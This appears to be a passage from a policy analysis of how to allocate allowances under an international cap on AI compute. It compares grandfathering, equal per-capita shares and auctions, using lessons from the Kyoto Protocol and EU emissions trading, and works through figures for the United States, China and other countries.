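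**Averaging several dates** gives less weight to an unusual period, such as a chip shortage or a last-minute rush. For compute, the result depends on whether governments average amounts or shares, because the stock grows so fast.

China had about 0.244 million of the world's 2.5 million H100e in March 2024, and 1.16 million of 20 million at the end of 2025. If governments add up the amounts on both dates, China's share is $1.404 / 22.5$, or 6.2 per cent. That gives it 1.25 million of the 20 million allowances, slightly more than the 1.16 million it would get from the later date alone. If they instead average its shares on the two dates, 9.8 and 5.8 per cent, it gets 7.8 per cent, or 1.56 million allowances. At $10,000 each, the difference between the two methods is worth about $3 billion.

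American companies would therefore prefer an average of amounts, while China would prefer an average of shares. Neither formula would remove much of a windfall that built up over several years. At Kyoto, the proposed average of emissions from 1988 to 1992 would have cut Russia's surplus by only about a seventh.

**Stricter targets for holders with windfalls.** Negotiators could keep a simple baseline date but give some holders a lower percentage of their baseline, as the EU did with Germany. With the March 2024 baseline, a target of about 60 per cent would give China as many allowances as it had legal chips at the end of 2025. In principle, this method can remove any windfall that negotiators can identify.

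The difficulty is getting countries to consent. Germany accepted its strict target as part of a bloc whose other members received the allowances it gave up. Russia had no such ties, and its target was loosened in the last days at Kyoto. China's position would be much more like Russia's. Governments could use this method more easily on their own companies, since they can set percentages by law.

Under automatic rebasing, a treaty would cancel allowances that a holder no longer needs, as Kyoto's Article 3.7ter did for countries whose emissions had fallen. This would remove a surplus that appeared after the reference date. But if future allowances depend on current use, holders have a reason to keep using compute they don't need, as European cement plants kept up production to protect their permits.

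Export controls make rebasing harder to accept for compute than for emissions. In the earlier example of a cap that doubled in a year, export controls left China with a million spare allowances, which a rebasing rule would cancel. The United States could then shrink China's allocation by refusing to sell it chips. China would be unlikely to agree to that unless the rule made an exception for shortages caused by export controls.

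### Limits on selling and keeping allowances

**Resale and carry-over.** A limit on resale stops holders from profiting from a surplus, though the surplus remains. Kyoto's members restricted sales of carried-over allowances in 2012, and the few likely buyers promised not to buy any. Holders of surplus allowances would object to such a limit, and so would companies that needed more.

A resale limit on compute allowances would also be easy to get around. A state with 100,000 spare allowances could invite a foreign cloud company to build a data centre there and charge it extra for land or electricity. This would amount to selling the allowances, much as Ukraine exported part of its surplus as project credits through Joint Implementation. It might be worth permitting, though, since a poor state would get a data centre as well as the money.

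Limits on carry-over affect only allowances that companies use up, such as permits to make a new chip, and not permanent allowances to hold one. If unused permits expire each year, a surplus can't build up for a decade as Kyoto's did. But the price can crash as surplus permits near expiry, as it did in the trial phase of the EU's trading system. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save their allowances.

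If allowances were permanent, governments could tie each free one to an existing chip, cancel it when the chip retired, and sell a new allowance in its place. Owners could keep using chips they had already bought, but would lose the advantage of a free allowance when those chips retired.

This would remove most of the windfall. Suppose investors expect a return of 8 per cent a year, so a permanent allowance worth $10,000 brings in $800 a year. An allowance that lasts only five years is then worth about $3,200:

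$$\frac{800}{1.08} + \frac{800}{1.08^2} + \dots + \frac{800}{1.08^5} \approx 3{,}200$$

That is about a third of a permanent allowance's value. If demand for compute kept growing, the reduction would be even larger, because most of a permanent allowance's income would come in later years.

The largest owners would object, because they would have to pay for allowances every time they replaced their chips. They would also have a reason to keep old chips plugged in or to report failed ones as working. Similarly, some airlines have flown nearly empty planes because they generally have to use at least 80 per cent of a series of landing slots at a busy airport to keep it. Governments could avoid the problem by cancelling all free allowances on a fixed date, for example five years after the cap began, whether or not the chips were still in use.

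### Equal shares and auctions compared

The table compares equal shares and auctions with grandfathering, using the same cap of 20 million allowances at $10,000 each and a reference date at the end of 2025. For China, it counts only legal chips. Equal shares divide the allowances among 8.2 billion people, or 2.4 allowances per thousand people. The table also assumes that holders trade until everyone can keep running the chips they have.

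| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held (million H100e) | 16.0 | 1.16 | 2.84 |
| Grandfathering: free allowances (million) | 16.0 | 1.16 | 2.84 |
| Grandfathering: value of the free allowances | $160 billion | $12 billion | $28 billion |
| Equal shares: free allowances (million) | 0.85 | 3.45 | 15.7 |
| Equal shares: result of trade | pays $152 billion | earns $23 billion | earns $129 billion |
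| Auction: cost of allowances | $160 billion | $12 billion | $28 billion |

In the textbook case, where every government is willing to sell its spare allowances, the same chips run in the same places after trade under all three rules, and only the payments differ. But China could well keep its 2.3 million spare allowances if it cared more about limiting American computing power than about the $23 billion from selling them. American companies would then have to switch off chips or pay a higher price to someone else, so the United States would probably object to equal shares even if it didn't mind the cost.

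Equal shares would also create a much larger surplus than Kyoto did. About 15 million of the 20 million allowances would go to countries that had no chips to use them on. Their governments would have done nothing to earn the money from selling them, but could defend it on the grounds that everyone has an equal claim to a limited resource. Russia's allowances, by contrast, depended on how much coal and gas the Soviet Union had burnt. Selling the surplus wouldn't unexpectedly loosen the cap, since governments would have set the total expecting every allowance to be used.

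Sharing allowances equally among states, as the Diffusion Framework did with its import limits, would be much harder to defend. Each of the 193 UN members would get about 104,000 allowances, so Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would get as many as India.

An auction would remove the windfall from free allowances, but it would raise $200 billion, and governments would have to agree on how to divide that money instead of the allowances. If they shared it equally among the world's people, each person would get about $24. The United States would pay $160 billion and get back $8 billion, the same result as if the allowances had been allocated equally per person. If governments returned the money in proportion to past holdings, the result would be the same as grandfathering.

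A national auction, which Plan A would use, avoids that problem because each government keeps the revenue from its own cap. Auctioning removes the windfall that companies would get from free allowances, but a country still gains if its cap is generous.

Chip owners would probably lose less from a national auction than they claimed. If a cap pushed up the rent on a chip by $800 a year, an owner who paid $800 a year for the allowance would be no worse off. Tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic would pay the higher rent whether or not the allowances were free, so they would have little reason to support free allowances for their cloud providers.

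Europe's power market shows the same thing. Even in the least favourable scenario that Sijm and colleagues modelled, about a tenth of the free permits would have covered the companies' losses. Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their permits.

### The cost of leaving no windfall

The main argument against removing every windfall is that states might then refuse to join. Kyoto's defenders made a similar case for the Russian surplus, which had to be worth more than the cost of joining ($pS > k$). A state that considers a compute cap may also care about limiting its rivals. Let $W$ be the free allowances it receives and $V$ the value it puts on the limits that others accept. It gains from joining if

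$$pW + V > k$$

Russia had little to gain from other countries' emission cuts, so $V$ was small and the surplus had to provide most of its incentive to join. With compute, $V$ could be large, particularly for a country that fears falling behind. A country with a large $V$ would need few free allowances to join.

Whether China has that fear is disputed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that China may see no need for such an invasive agreement. It estimates that the United States leads in AI models by perhaps eight months and lists many industries where China is ahead, including batteries and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States would want one instead.

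Free allowances can't persuade both the United States and China to join, because under a fixed total, more for one means fewer for the other. A frozen cap with grandfathering would give the United States allowances worth $160 billion and preserve its lead. It would also hold China at about 6 per cent of the world's compute, giving it a strong reason to refuse. Negotiators could give China extra allowances on top of the total, as Kyoto in effect did for Russia, but an extra 2 million would raise the cap by 10 per cent.

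They could also mix the rules. If they divided 90 per cent of the allowances by past holdings and 10 per cent by population, the United States would receive 14.5 million instead of the 16 million it would receive based on past holdings alone, a loss of about $15 billion. China would receive 20 per cent more, and the rest of the world 45 per cent more. A small share for population would therefore help countries with few chips a lot, at a modest cost to the largest holder.

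Access to chips may be a better incentive than allowances. Without the chips to use an allowance, China can only sell it, so easing export controls could be worth more to China. That would fit the Russian case, where trade talks with the EU seem to have mattered more than income from allowances. The Diffusion Framework also offered access, by doubling the chip limit for countries that signed an agreement, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it was clear whether the offer would work.

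A windfall based on past chip holdings may also miss countries whose cooperation the cap needs. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Several of them make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a cap on chip production would be hard to enforce without them. A baseline of chips held would give them few allowances, so they would probably need a separate payment, such as a share of auction revenue.

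The participation argument is much weaker for companies than for states, which can stay out of a treaty. Companies have to obey the law of the countries where they operate. They can lobby against a cap or threaten to move, and some compensation might soften their opposition. That could justify free allowances for chips they already own, but only for as long as those chips last. Governments could still negotiate generous national caps with one another and then auction the allowances at home.
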